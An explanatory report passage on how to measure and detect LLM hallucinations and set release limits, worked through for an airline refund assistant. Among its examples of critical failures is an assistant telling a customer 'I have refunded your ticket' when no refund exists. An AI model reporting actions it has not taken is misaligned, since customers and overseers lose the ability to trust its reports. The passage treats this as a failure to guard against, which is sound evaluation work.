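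The targets were small or older models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, and every test was a single question and answer. As Lee and colleagues stress, the results don't estimate how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use, because the search looks for the worst prompts. The airline could use the search to find faults before release and then measure how often they occur on ordinary customer messages.

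### When the judge model is wrong

A judge model's mistakes can be more numerous than the hallucinations it is looking for. Suppose the airline's judge checks 10,000 claims, of which 200 (2%) are hallucinations. It catches 90% of the hallucinations but also flags 5% of the sound claims:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucination** | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| **Sound claim** | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
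| **Total** | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Only 180 of the 670 flagged claims, about 27%, are real hallucinations. There are 49 sound claims for every hallucination, so even a judge with a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

These errors also hide differences between systems. If a second assistant has a true rate of 1%, its measured rate with the same judge will be 5.85%. The first assistant hallucinates twice as often, but its measured rate is only about 15% higher. Rates per response are distorted more. An answer with ten sound claims has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰), if the judge's mistakes are independent.

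The airline can correct the estimate if it knows the judge's error rates. Let *r* be the true rate, *m* the measured rate, *s* the share of hallucinations the judge catches and *a* its false-alarm rate. Then

*m* = *sr* + *a*(1 − *r*)

and solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*m* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*)

Here that is (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. To estimate *s* and *a*, people label a sample of claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to be large, because the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, *a*. With an estimate of 4% for *a*, the formula would give 3.1%, and with 6% it would give 0.8%. A random sample of 1,000 claims would also contain only about 20 hallucinations from which to estimate *s*.

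It is often more efficient to sample the flagged and passed claims separately. Suppose staff label 200 flagged claims and find 54 real hallucinations (27%), then label 500 passed claims and find one (0.2%). The estimated total is

0.27 × 670 + 0.002 × 9,330 ≈ 200

which again gives a rate of 2%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the passed claims. One hallucination in 500 is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.1%, or roughly 100 missed hallucinations instead of 19. Staff who review only the flagged claims will remove the false alarms but never learn what the judge missed.

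The correction applies only to the system and material in the sample. A judge may raise more false alarms on long answers or on an unfamiliar model's style, so each assistant the airline compares needs its own labels. Human labelers also make mistakes, and having two people label some of the same claims shows how often they disagree.

Changing the judge can change the result considerably. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, which used Llama 3.1 8B as judge, the search for unsupported additions succeeded in 71.4% of cases. With Qwen2.5-7B as judge, it succeeded in 46.0%. The judge also guided the rewriting, so some of the difference may come from different prompts.

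Published hallucination rates often lack the details a reader needs to judge how far off they might be. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2%, and by the next day as 4.2% again. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, its surrounding software and the run. That noise is as large as the rate itself. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the model's technical documentation didn't give the number of test items. A rate of 4.2% would have a 95% margin of error of nearly two percentage points either way with 500 items, and about 0.4 points with 10,000.

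### Wrong references and missing evidence

Sometimes the judge applies the reference correctly but the reference is wrong. Bang and colleagues found incorrect reference answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. A system that answers such an item correctly is marked wrong, and having people relabel the answer won't help if they trust the same reference. The airline should have someone reread the policy whenever a normally reliable assistant fails an item.

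References also go out of date. If the airline extends the Saver refund period to 48 hours on 1 July, a test written in June will mark the new correct answer as contradicted. Each test item should therefore record which policy version it uses. When a judge checks claims by web search, it should save a copy of each page, because the page may change before somebody disputes the verdict.

Experts may also disagree, as when two medical bodies recommend different treatments. HalluHard partly avoids choosing between them by checking each claim against the source the model cited, so an answer can pass by accurately reporting either recommendation. But an answer that accurately reports an unreliable website can also pass.

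A claim labeled "not found" may still be true, so this label needs the most care. Suppose the airline checks 100 claims against its policy and finds 90 supported, 3 contradicted and 7 missing from the policy. Staff investigate the seven and find that five are true, such as the opening hours of a ticket desk, and two are invented. The unsupported rate is 10%, but only 5% of the claims are false. The airline should report the two figures separately.

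## Detecting hallucination without a reference answer

The airline can't check everything its assistant writes against a policy or an encyclopedia. A customer may ask for a letter to her insurer explaining a cancelled trip, and no reference answer can list everything such a letter could truthfully contain. Some claims concern private records that the airline can't show to outside graders. After release, the assistant will also get new questions every day that have no reference answers.

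Testers therefore look for warning signs in the model's own behaviour. They can repeat a question to see whether the answer changes, examine the model's internal activity, or ask the model how confident it is. A detector turns such a sign into a score for each answer, and the airline can keep using the detector after release. The score measures something that tends to accompany errors, not whether a claim is true, and the strength of that link varies a great deal.

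### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that picks a birthday at random will probably pick a different one next time. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, relies on this. It samples more responses to the same prompt and checks whether they contradict the sentences in the original. The idea, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), is that a model's responses agree more when it has the relevant knowledge. If the assistant mentions a medical waiver rule once and nine more replies say illness makes no difference, the sentence about the waiver gets a high inconsistency score.

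In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compare answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. A detector that compared only the wording would treat them as different. Entropy measures how widely a set of outcomes is spread, and semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of a model's answers are spread.

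The model answers the same question several times (ten in the main experiments). A program then groups the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true while the other was false. For example, "You can't get your money back" and "this ticket is non-refundable" go into one group. "Refundable within 24 hours" and "refundable within 24 hours if you bought it from us" go into separate groups because the second doesn't imply the first.

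The last step is to compute the entropy. If *p*ⱼ is the share of answers in group *j*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

Suppose the airline asks ten times how long a customer has to cancel a Saver ticket. Seven answers give 24 hours, two give 48 hours and one gives a week. Then

*H* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The score is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Some papers use logarithms to base 2 and report bits, which gives the same answers a score of 1.16. If no two of ten answers agree, the score reaches its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a scale from 0 to 1, on which the example scores 0.35.

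If all ten replies cite the invented waiver rule, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero because ln 1 is zero. Ten correct replies also have an entropy of zero, so no threshold on this score can separate them from the ten false ones.

The version above counts answers. The original weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but many providers don't offer access to those probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well.

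The grouping can also go wrong. A model asked for the launch date of a British television service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these answers in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer. Long texts are even harder to group, because two accurate biographies may cover different parts of a life. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split a biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

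### Measuring how well a detector works

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose two wrong answers have entropies of 0.80 and 0, and three right answers have entropies of 0, 0.33 and 0.50. The wrong answer at 0.80 has higher entropy than all three right ones. The other wrong answer ties with one and is lower than two. Counting the tie as half, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in 3.5 of 6 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.58.

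Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. The models they tested, including Llama 2 and Falcon, are now several generations old.

Newer tests have mostly produced lower figures. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports 0.66 to 0.78 with three small open models. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, and 0.58 for the best approximation of SelfCheckGPT. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, commercial models from 2025. In one set of results, the counting version scored 0.76 on trivia, 0.59 on biomedical questions and 0.53 on school maths.

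A detector's AUROC therefore depends at least as much on the kind of question as on the method. None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026, so an airline building on one of those models would have to measure the detector's AUROC on its own.

### Falsehoods that a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. Asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, although the instructions were identical. They state that the method doesn't cover errors a model makes consistently, such as a misconception it learned from its training data. (The word "confabulation" needs care, because *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for errors that recur however the question is phrased, which is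 nearly the opposite.)

Repeated errors are common enough to matter. When Li, Dai and Li sampled Llama 3 8B ten times per question on SQuAD, the model gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its hallucinations. That figure covers only one small model and one benchmark, and it excludes false answers that were worded differently but meant the same thing, which also have zero semantic entropy.

Taking more samples helps expose a false answer only if the model sometimes gives a different one. If a false answer appears in 95% of runs, ten samples will all agree about 60% of the time, and 50 samples only about 8% of the time.

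The airline could also reword the question between samples. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* separates errors that disappear under an equivalent phrasing from those that survive every phrasing. Rewording can expose the first kind, but errors of the second kind still look like answers the model knows.

Li and colleagues tried to make models' errors less stable. They trained models to express one correct answer in many different ways, expecting that a model with more varied output would also vary its meaning when it didn't know the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.73 to 0.84. But ordinary training on the same task raised it to 0.80, so the added variety accounts for only part of the gain. The method also requires permission to retrain the model, which buyers of commercial systems usually lack.

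### Signals inside the model

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model's answer will be correct. To build one, the airline would collect questions with known answers, record the model's activations on each, and mark which ones the model got right. Once trained on this data, the probe can score new questions that have no reference answer.

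Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared such a probe with semantic entropy on four small open models. Their probe reads the activations for the question, before the model has written anything. These are the AUROC values on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
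| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Neither method is better on every model. Many of Qwen's answers had near-zero entropy, but some of them were wrong. The probe's scores for these answers varied and were often higher for the hallucinations. This is the best evidence in the study that a model's internals can reveal a falsehood that repeated sampling misses.

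Probes also take little compute to run, since the model has to answer only once. Their main weakness is that they may not work on new material. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than its test questions. An airline that trained a probe on refund questions couldn't assume it would work on questions about pets in the cabin. The airline would also need access to the model's activations, which it wouldn't have if it used the model through another company's service.

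### Stated confidence

The easiest approach is to ask the model how sure it is. Researchers judge the reply in two ways, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 are correct. AUROC measures discrimination, which is the model's ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

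Suppose an assistant reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Another assistant reports 99% confidence whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, since none of its answers at 95% are correct, but rejecting answers below 97% would catch every error.

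Stated confidence is often too high, according to *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026). For the airline, poor discrimination is the worse problem. Testers can correct overconfidence by comparing an assistant's stated confidence with its results and adjusting the numbers, but this adjustment can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never perfectly separate their correct answers from their errors. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC for realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They propose a more modest goal called faithful uncertainty, in which the uncertainty a model expresses matches how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. They consider this part of metacognition, the ability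 to recognise one's own uncertainty and act on it.

Yona and colleagues argue that this goal is achievable because it depends only on the model's internal state. Meeting it would help the customer who gets "24 hours" on seven tries out of ten, because the assistant could tell her that it isn't sure. It wouldn't help with the waiver rule that appears every time, because the assistant would state the rule confidently and still meet the goal. Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes and say that only more knowledge can fix them.

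Some researchers think models contain a usable signal of truth that better methods than today's probes could extract. Yona and colleagues doubt that one signal covers every obscure fact, because existing probes generalise poorly to new material. Phillips and colleagues' results for Qwen give the first view some support, but only for short questions and with labelled training data, and the question remains open.

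### Forty-six detectors on four tasks

Agnimo and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They applied 46 uncertainty scores to three models on four tasks: responses about a supplied text (RAGTruth), short factual answers, long factual answers, and questions about things that don't exist. The last three tasks come from HalluLens. They used ten samples for scores that needed repeated answers.

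The table gives average AUROC over the three models for five simple or well-known scores. The last row is AlignScore, a program that sees a reference text and so shows what a reference adds:

| Score | Supplied text | Short answers | Long answers | Non-existent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
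| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| The model's verdict on its own answer | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Length of the response | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| AlignScore, with a reference | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Claim-conditioned probability tests whether the other words the model might have generated at each step would have changed the meaning. The researchers obtained the model's own verdict by asking it whether its answer was true and recording the probability of "True".

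The task with a supplied text is the closest to the airline's, and semantic entropy did worse than chance on it. For Mistral 7B, its AUROC was 0.32, so the unfaithful responses tended to be more consistent. No other score in the study beat response length on this task by more than a negligible margin. For Llama 2 13B, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Before generating ten samples per answer, the airline should check whether a word count works just as well.

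A detector that did well on one task often did badly on another. Agnimo and colleagues compared the detectors' rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement between tasks for the same model averaged only 0.09 to 0.13, while agreement between models on the same task was 0.30 to 0.71. A detector's result on trivia is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on refund letters, even for the same model.

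Two detectors that measure how unusual a response's activations are compared with earlier examples did consistently poorly, ranking among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated response may not look unusual because the model produces it the same way as any other.

The study's main weakness is its choice of models. RAGTruth has human labels only for responses from older models, so the researchers used Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2. On the short questions, 86% to 93% of the scored answers were wrong. Current models get far more right, and their remaining errors may be of a different kind. The finding that detectors need testing on the task at hand will probably remain valid for longer than the individual numbers.

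### False answers that look like true ones

Methods that rely on samples or activations all cost money or require access to the model. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) asks what a detector can do with only the question and one answer. He uses embeddings, which represent each text's content as a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together.

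One taxonomy has three types of hallucination. In the first, the answer stays close to the question but ignores the supplied document. In the second, it introduces foreign material, such as an invented institution. Both can be detectable in the embeddings. The third type is harder to detect this way because it has the same vocabulary and form as the correct answer but gets the fact wrong. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are equally natural replies to a question about Australia's capital, and embeddings reflect how people use words, not whether a statement is true.

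Marín tested the last type on 817 pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA. His measure had an AUROC of 0.54 on held-out questions, which is close to chance. Simple similarity to the question scored 0.37 and a standard entailment program scored 0.31, so both tended to score the common misconception higher than the truth. A trained classifier reached 0.73, but Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers were longer and more cautious.

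For the airline, "refundable within 48 hours" is an error of this type. It differs from the correct sentence by one number.

Marín also found that a benchmark can make detection look too easy. He asked a non-expert to answer 212 questions from memory, then measured how often the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one was. Guessing would give 50%. The correct answer was closer in 69% to 78% of the pairs, depending on the embedding model, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval, a benchmark of falsehoods that ChatGPT wrote on request.

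He suggests that a model leaves traces when instructed to write something false. But when he had a Claude model write false answers to his own 212 questions, the figure was 73% to 76%, about the same as for the human answers. The instruction alone therefore can't explain why HaluEval is easier, and HaluEval's questions or answer formats may matter more. One person wrote all the human answers, so they may reflect that person's habits.

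### What abstention costs

Once the airline has a detector, it can have the assistant abstain whenever the warning score is above a threshold. A lower threshold avoids more errors but also withholds more correct answers.

Yona and colleagues' simulation, in which a model had to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, also shows how the cost depends on AUROC. On 1,000 questions, the target means cutting 250 wrong answers to 50, if the 5% is a share of all questions. The table converts their percentages into counts:

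| AUROC | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers withheld (of 750) | Share wrong among the answers still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 200 | 390 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 200 | about 210 | 8% |
| 0.95 or more | 200 | fewer than 38 | under 7% |

At an AUROC of 0.71, the assistant gives up almost two right answers for every error it avoids. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a right answer saves and a wrong one costs. For refunds, the earlier figures were $5 saved per right answer and $45 lost per wrong one, so the airline would lose $1,950 in savings and avoid $9,000 in losses. For baggage questions, where a wrong answer costs only $5, it would lose the same $1,950 to avoid $1,000.

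To choose a threshold, the airline needs some questions with known answers. Phillips and colleagues chose the most permissive threshold that met the target error rate on such a set, then tested it on new questions. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy-based scores could bring the error rate among the answers given down to 15% only if the model answered almost nothing. When the target was strict, the actual error rate stayed well above it.

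Ties at zero can cause this. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 90 of those are wrong. Even the strictest threshold accepts all 600, so 15% of the answers given are wrong, and the only way to be stricter is to answer nothing. AUROC can still look respectable here because it averages over all thresholds. The airline should therefore check the error rate at the threshold it plans to use.

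### Combining detectors with other checks

One response to these limits is to combine scores that miss different errors. Phillips and colleagues fed semantic entropy and their probe into a simple statistical model. The combination generally detected more errors than entropy alone and came closer to strict error targets. The clearest exception was a set of difficult medical questions, where it did not reliably come closer to the targets than entropy alone. *BEACON* combines 31 features, including agreement between paraphrases, and reports an AUROC of 0.82 in its best run, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy. That result probably overstates what another user would get, because it is the best run on the developers' own benchmark.

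Combining scores can still miss falsehoods that a model repeats. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines the probabilities of individual words with a comparison of meanings, and notes that hallucinations a model states with consistent confidence remain hard to identify. A second model might expose such an error by disagreeing with the first, but not if both learned the same misconception.

A system can also use the score to decide when to look something up. Yona and colleagues argue that an agent needs to recognise its own uncertainty to know when to search and how far to trust what it finds. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as a possible safety gate in medicine. It also recommends retrieval from approved sources, so that the system can refuse to answer when it finds no evidence.

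If the gate controls whether retrieval happens, though, both checks can miss the worst errors. The assistant that cites the waiver rule in all ten samples has an entropy of zero, so it would never look the rule up. For refund questions, the airline would do better to retrieve the policy every time and check the reply against it, and use the uncertainty score only for questions its documents don't cover.

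## From test results to a decision to release

The airline can now measure how often rewording a question changes its assistant's answer and how often the assistant cites a refund rule that isn't in the policy. To base a release decision on these measurements, it has to set a limit for each before the test begins, because managers who have already seen a result of 3% can easily argue that 3% is acceptable.

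### What the assistant may do

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) take methods that engineers developed for machines and apply them to AI. They argue that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a clear definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and documented evidence. They list brittleness and hallucination as separate failure modes. A large change in performance after a paraphrase or a tool fault is a sign of brittleness, while missing citations and contradictions of a source are signs of hallucination.

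The airline starts with the conditions of use and writes down what the assistant may do:

| Request | Permitted response |
|---|---|
| Baggage and seating questions | Answer without help |
| Refund rules for tickets bought directly from the airline | Answer and cite the policy section |
| Payment of a refund | Prepare the payment for a staff member to approve |
| Bereavement, illness or a legal threat | Pass the customer to staff |

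Once these uses are defined, the testers know which responses to mark as correct. Referring a bereaved customer to staff is correct, but referring a routine question about a Saver ticket is an abstention, which takes up staff time.

### Separate limits for flips and hallucinations

Some failures cost far more than others. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its average severity. Suppose 1% of refund conversations contain a false rule that costs the airline $45, and one in 10,000 leads to a mistaken $10,000 payout on a group booking. The false rules cost an average of $0.45 per conversation and the payouts cost $1.00, so the payouts cost more than twice as much overall even though they are a hundred times rarer.

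The airline therefore sets limits by severity, with one for each kind of failure. These figures are only examples:

| Severity | Flip between wordings | Limit | Hallucination | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | An answer becomes a transfer to staff | 10% | Wrong opening hours for a ticket desk | 3% |
| Serious | "Refundable" becomes "not refundable", or the reverse | 2% | A false refund rule | 1% |
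| Critical | A refusal becomes a large payment | 0.1% | "I have refunded your ticket" when no refund exists | 0.1% |

Each limit applies to the share of questions with at least one failing reply. A false waiver rule that appears under only one wording of a question can count against both serious limits, because customers get opposite answers and one of those answers cites a rule that doesn't exist. A good result on one limit can't make up for a bad result on the other. If the airline averaged the two, an assistant that never invented anything could pass while giving opposite answers on 3% of questions.

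### How many trials a rare failure needs

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose the assistant fails on a share *r* of questions. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *r* at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so

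*r* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, a rate of 1% is still possible. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. If the test does find failures, the 3 becomes a larger number, such as 4.74 for one failure and 6.30 for two:

| Failures found | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 47,500 |
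| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 | 77,500 |

The smallest test, which allows no failures, is more likely to reject a good assistant than a larger test that allows one or two. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, well within a 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

Testing against the critical limits of 0.1% would take at least 3,000 different questions, which is probably more than the airline can write and check. It can use ordinary software controls for these cases instead. Code can send the message "I have refunded your ticket" only after the database shows a refund, and a staff member can approve every payment. The airline then has to test the code and the approval step, which is much easier than testing everything the model might write. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend keeping such controls on irreversible actions until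 the controls have proved reliable in use.

### Ten wordings of one question

Suppose the airline writes 30 refund questions in ten wordings each and finds no false rules in the 300 replies. It can't claim an upper limit of 1% on the rate of false rules, because the ten replies to one question aren't independent. If the assistant has misunderstood the rule for tickets bought with air miles, it will probably get that question wrong in most wordings. Correct replies to nine more wordings of a question also add little evidence about other rules.

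Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between replies to the same question. For *m* questions in *k* wordings, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information is roughly

*mk*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between wordings | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

The airline can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, since every reply has the same outcome. It can use a value from an earlier test in which some replies failed, or cautiously assume that ρ is 1 and count questions instead of replies. The ten wordings are still useful for finding flips, which a test with one wording per question can't detect.

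When a test finds failures, evaluators can use a generalized linear mixed model to estimate the uncertainty in the results. The model gives each question its own difficulty, so ten replies to one hard question don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST reports that these models can measure uncertainty more precisely than the simpler methods most evaluators use, if evaluators specify them correctly.

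Failures also cluster in real use. Pan and colleagues analysed California reports of self-driving test cars leaving autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would have if the events had been independent. When the researchers assumed independence, Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling slightly, but once they allowed for the extra variation, the trend was indistinguishable from zero.

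### The airline's test

The airline collects 300 different refund questions from old customer messages and hides them from the engineers who write the assistant's instructions. Each question has five versions, the original and four variants written by customers. Some variants change a fact and therefore the correct answer. With three runs per version, the test takes 4,500 conversations. Another 60 questions concern bereavement and other subjects that the assistant must pass to staff.

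The testers run the whole assistant, including its search of the policy pages and its connection to a copy of the booking database, because a system can lead to a wrong action even when no single part seems to have failed. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it.

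Testing the whole assistant also avoids overestimating its safety checks. Suppose the assistant states a false rule in 1% of replies, and a second model that reviews the replies misses 10% of false rules. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.1%, but this assumes the models fail independently. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. The airline should therefore count the false rules that get past the reviewer.

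In a separate round, testers deliberately make conditions worse. Pan and colleagues call this accelerated testing and describe three ways to do it: running more tasks, damaging the inputs, and disturbing the surroundings. The airline could simulate a holiday rush, add typos to messages, and make the database time out. This round may expose faults that would take months to appear with ordinary messages. The airline reports its failure rate separately because it doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

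In the main round, the assistant answers 96% of the 4,500 messages correctly. The serious failures look worse:

| Serious failure | Questions affected | Rate | 95% upper limit | Airline's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite refund answers | 9 of 300 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 2% |
| False refund rule | 2 of 300 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 1% |

The measured rate of false rules is below the airline's limit, but the upper end of its confidence interval isn't. Whether this counts as a failure depends on who has the burden of proof. An airline that wants evidence of safety before release should use the upper end, while one that only wants to screen out bad systems could use the measured rate. The airline has to choose between the two before the test.

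The assistant also referred all 60 questions about bereavement and similar matters to staff. That result shows only that it mishandles fewer than about 5% of such questions.

### Finding the cause and testing again

Seven of the nine flips concern tickets that the customer had already changed once, so the airline removes those tickets from the assistant's permitted uses and sends them to staff. One of the two false rules came from last year's policy, which the search tool still returned and the assistant repeated accurately, so the airline deletes the old page. In the other case, the assistant had the current policy but added a rule that wasn't in it. The airline also has code check that every policy section the assistant cites exists, although the code can't tell whether the section supports the answer.

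The airline needs new questions to recalculate the flip rate. It chose the exclusion because the seven questions failed, so the ones left after dropping them are no longer a fair sample.

The number of new questions depends partly on the judge model that looks for false rules. If the judge misses some of the questions with a false rule, the upper limit has to be larger. With one failure found and a judge that catches a share *s* of them, it becomes

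4.74/(*sn*)

Staff have checked a sample of the judge's verdicts, including some on answers it passed, and estimate that it catches 90% of false rules. The airline therefore needs about 527 questions to allow for one false rule, and it writes 550. Code compares the refund answers between wordings, so the flip results don't depend on the judge.

In the second round, the assistant gives opposite answers on three questions and states one false rule. The upper bounds are 1.4% for opposite answers and 0.96% for false rules, both within the allowed limits. The margin for false rules is small, and it would disappear if the judge caught only 80% of them.

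The airline should keep a record of every round of testing. An assistant that gives false rules 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a 300-question test that allows no failures. If the airline keeps retesting it without improving it, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is about 23%, so a pass after repeated failures is weak evidence.

Other results would have called for different decisions:

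| | False rules within the limit | False rules above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Flips within the limit** | Release for the permitted uses | Correct the source documents, or use fixed replies for refund rules |
| **Flips above the limit** | Have customers choose their request from a menu, or narrow the permitted uses | Hold the assistant back |

These remedies resemble those Pan and colleagues list. For brittleness, they suggest structured inputs and outputs and a safe mode to fall back on. For hallucination, they suggest having the system gather evidence before it answers and using separate checks to trace each claim to its source.

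### Retesting after a change

The results apply only to the version that the airline tested. Pan and colleagues write that the developer should document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest the affected parts.

When the refund policy changes, the airline needs to write new reference answers and repeat the refund questions. Renaming a field in the booking database requires new tests of the lookups. A new model requires repeating the whole test, because fragile questions differ from model to model. If the airline rents its model from another company, it should ask for a fixed version and for notice before any update.

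Repeating the same 550 questions shows what a change has broken, but the airline should save a separate set for release decisions, because the engineers will have adjusted the assistant to the first set.

### What official documents ask for

The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) calls hallucination "confabulation" and defines it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The profile notes that some commenters objected to "hallucination" because it attributes a human characteristic to a machine.

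The definition also covers output that departs from the input or contradicts an earlier statement in the same context. An assistant that tells a customer "yes" and then "no" in a single conversation is confabulating. If it says "yes" to one customer and "no" to another in separate conversations, the contradiction alone doesn't meet the definition, though the wrong answer may still count as a false statement. The profile's 12 risks include confabulation but not brittleness, although according to the profile, sensitivity to prompts may widen the gap between benchmarks and real use.

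The profile is voluntary. Among its suggested actions, NIST tells organisations to:

- set minimum thresholds for performance and review them as part of a "go/no-go" decision
- give the test results to the people who approve the release
- check sources and citations both before release and in use
- avoid drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests
- estimate the errors in the measurements themselves, as the airline did with its judge.

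It leaves the thresholds to each organisation. A recent report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the Australian government illustrates the advice on citations. Pan and colleagues note that the report contained references to works that don't exist and a made-up quotation from a court.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for high-risk systems, which must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. This general requirement contains no figure and doesn't mention brittleness or hallucination. Its closest term for brittleness is robustness, and for hallucination, accuracy. A non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that providers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use, and that systems should withstand errors,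 inconsistencies and faults.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for high-risk uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A refund assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so the airline may never have to comply with Article 15.

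Providers that must comply may find it hard to tell what counts as sufficient compliance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models.

Military systems are harder to test because an enemy may be trying to make them fail. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force, describes image classifiers that mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign after small changes to the picture. It also warns that changes such as dirt on a sensor or an update to its software can gradually reduce accuracy. The chapter recommends testing on data that the developers set aside, then testing in operational conditions and under attack by a "red team" that plays the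 enemy.

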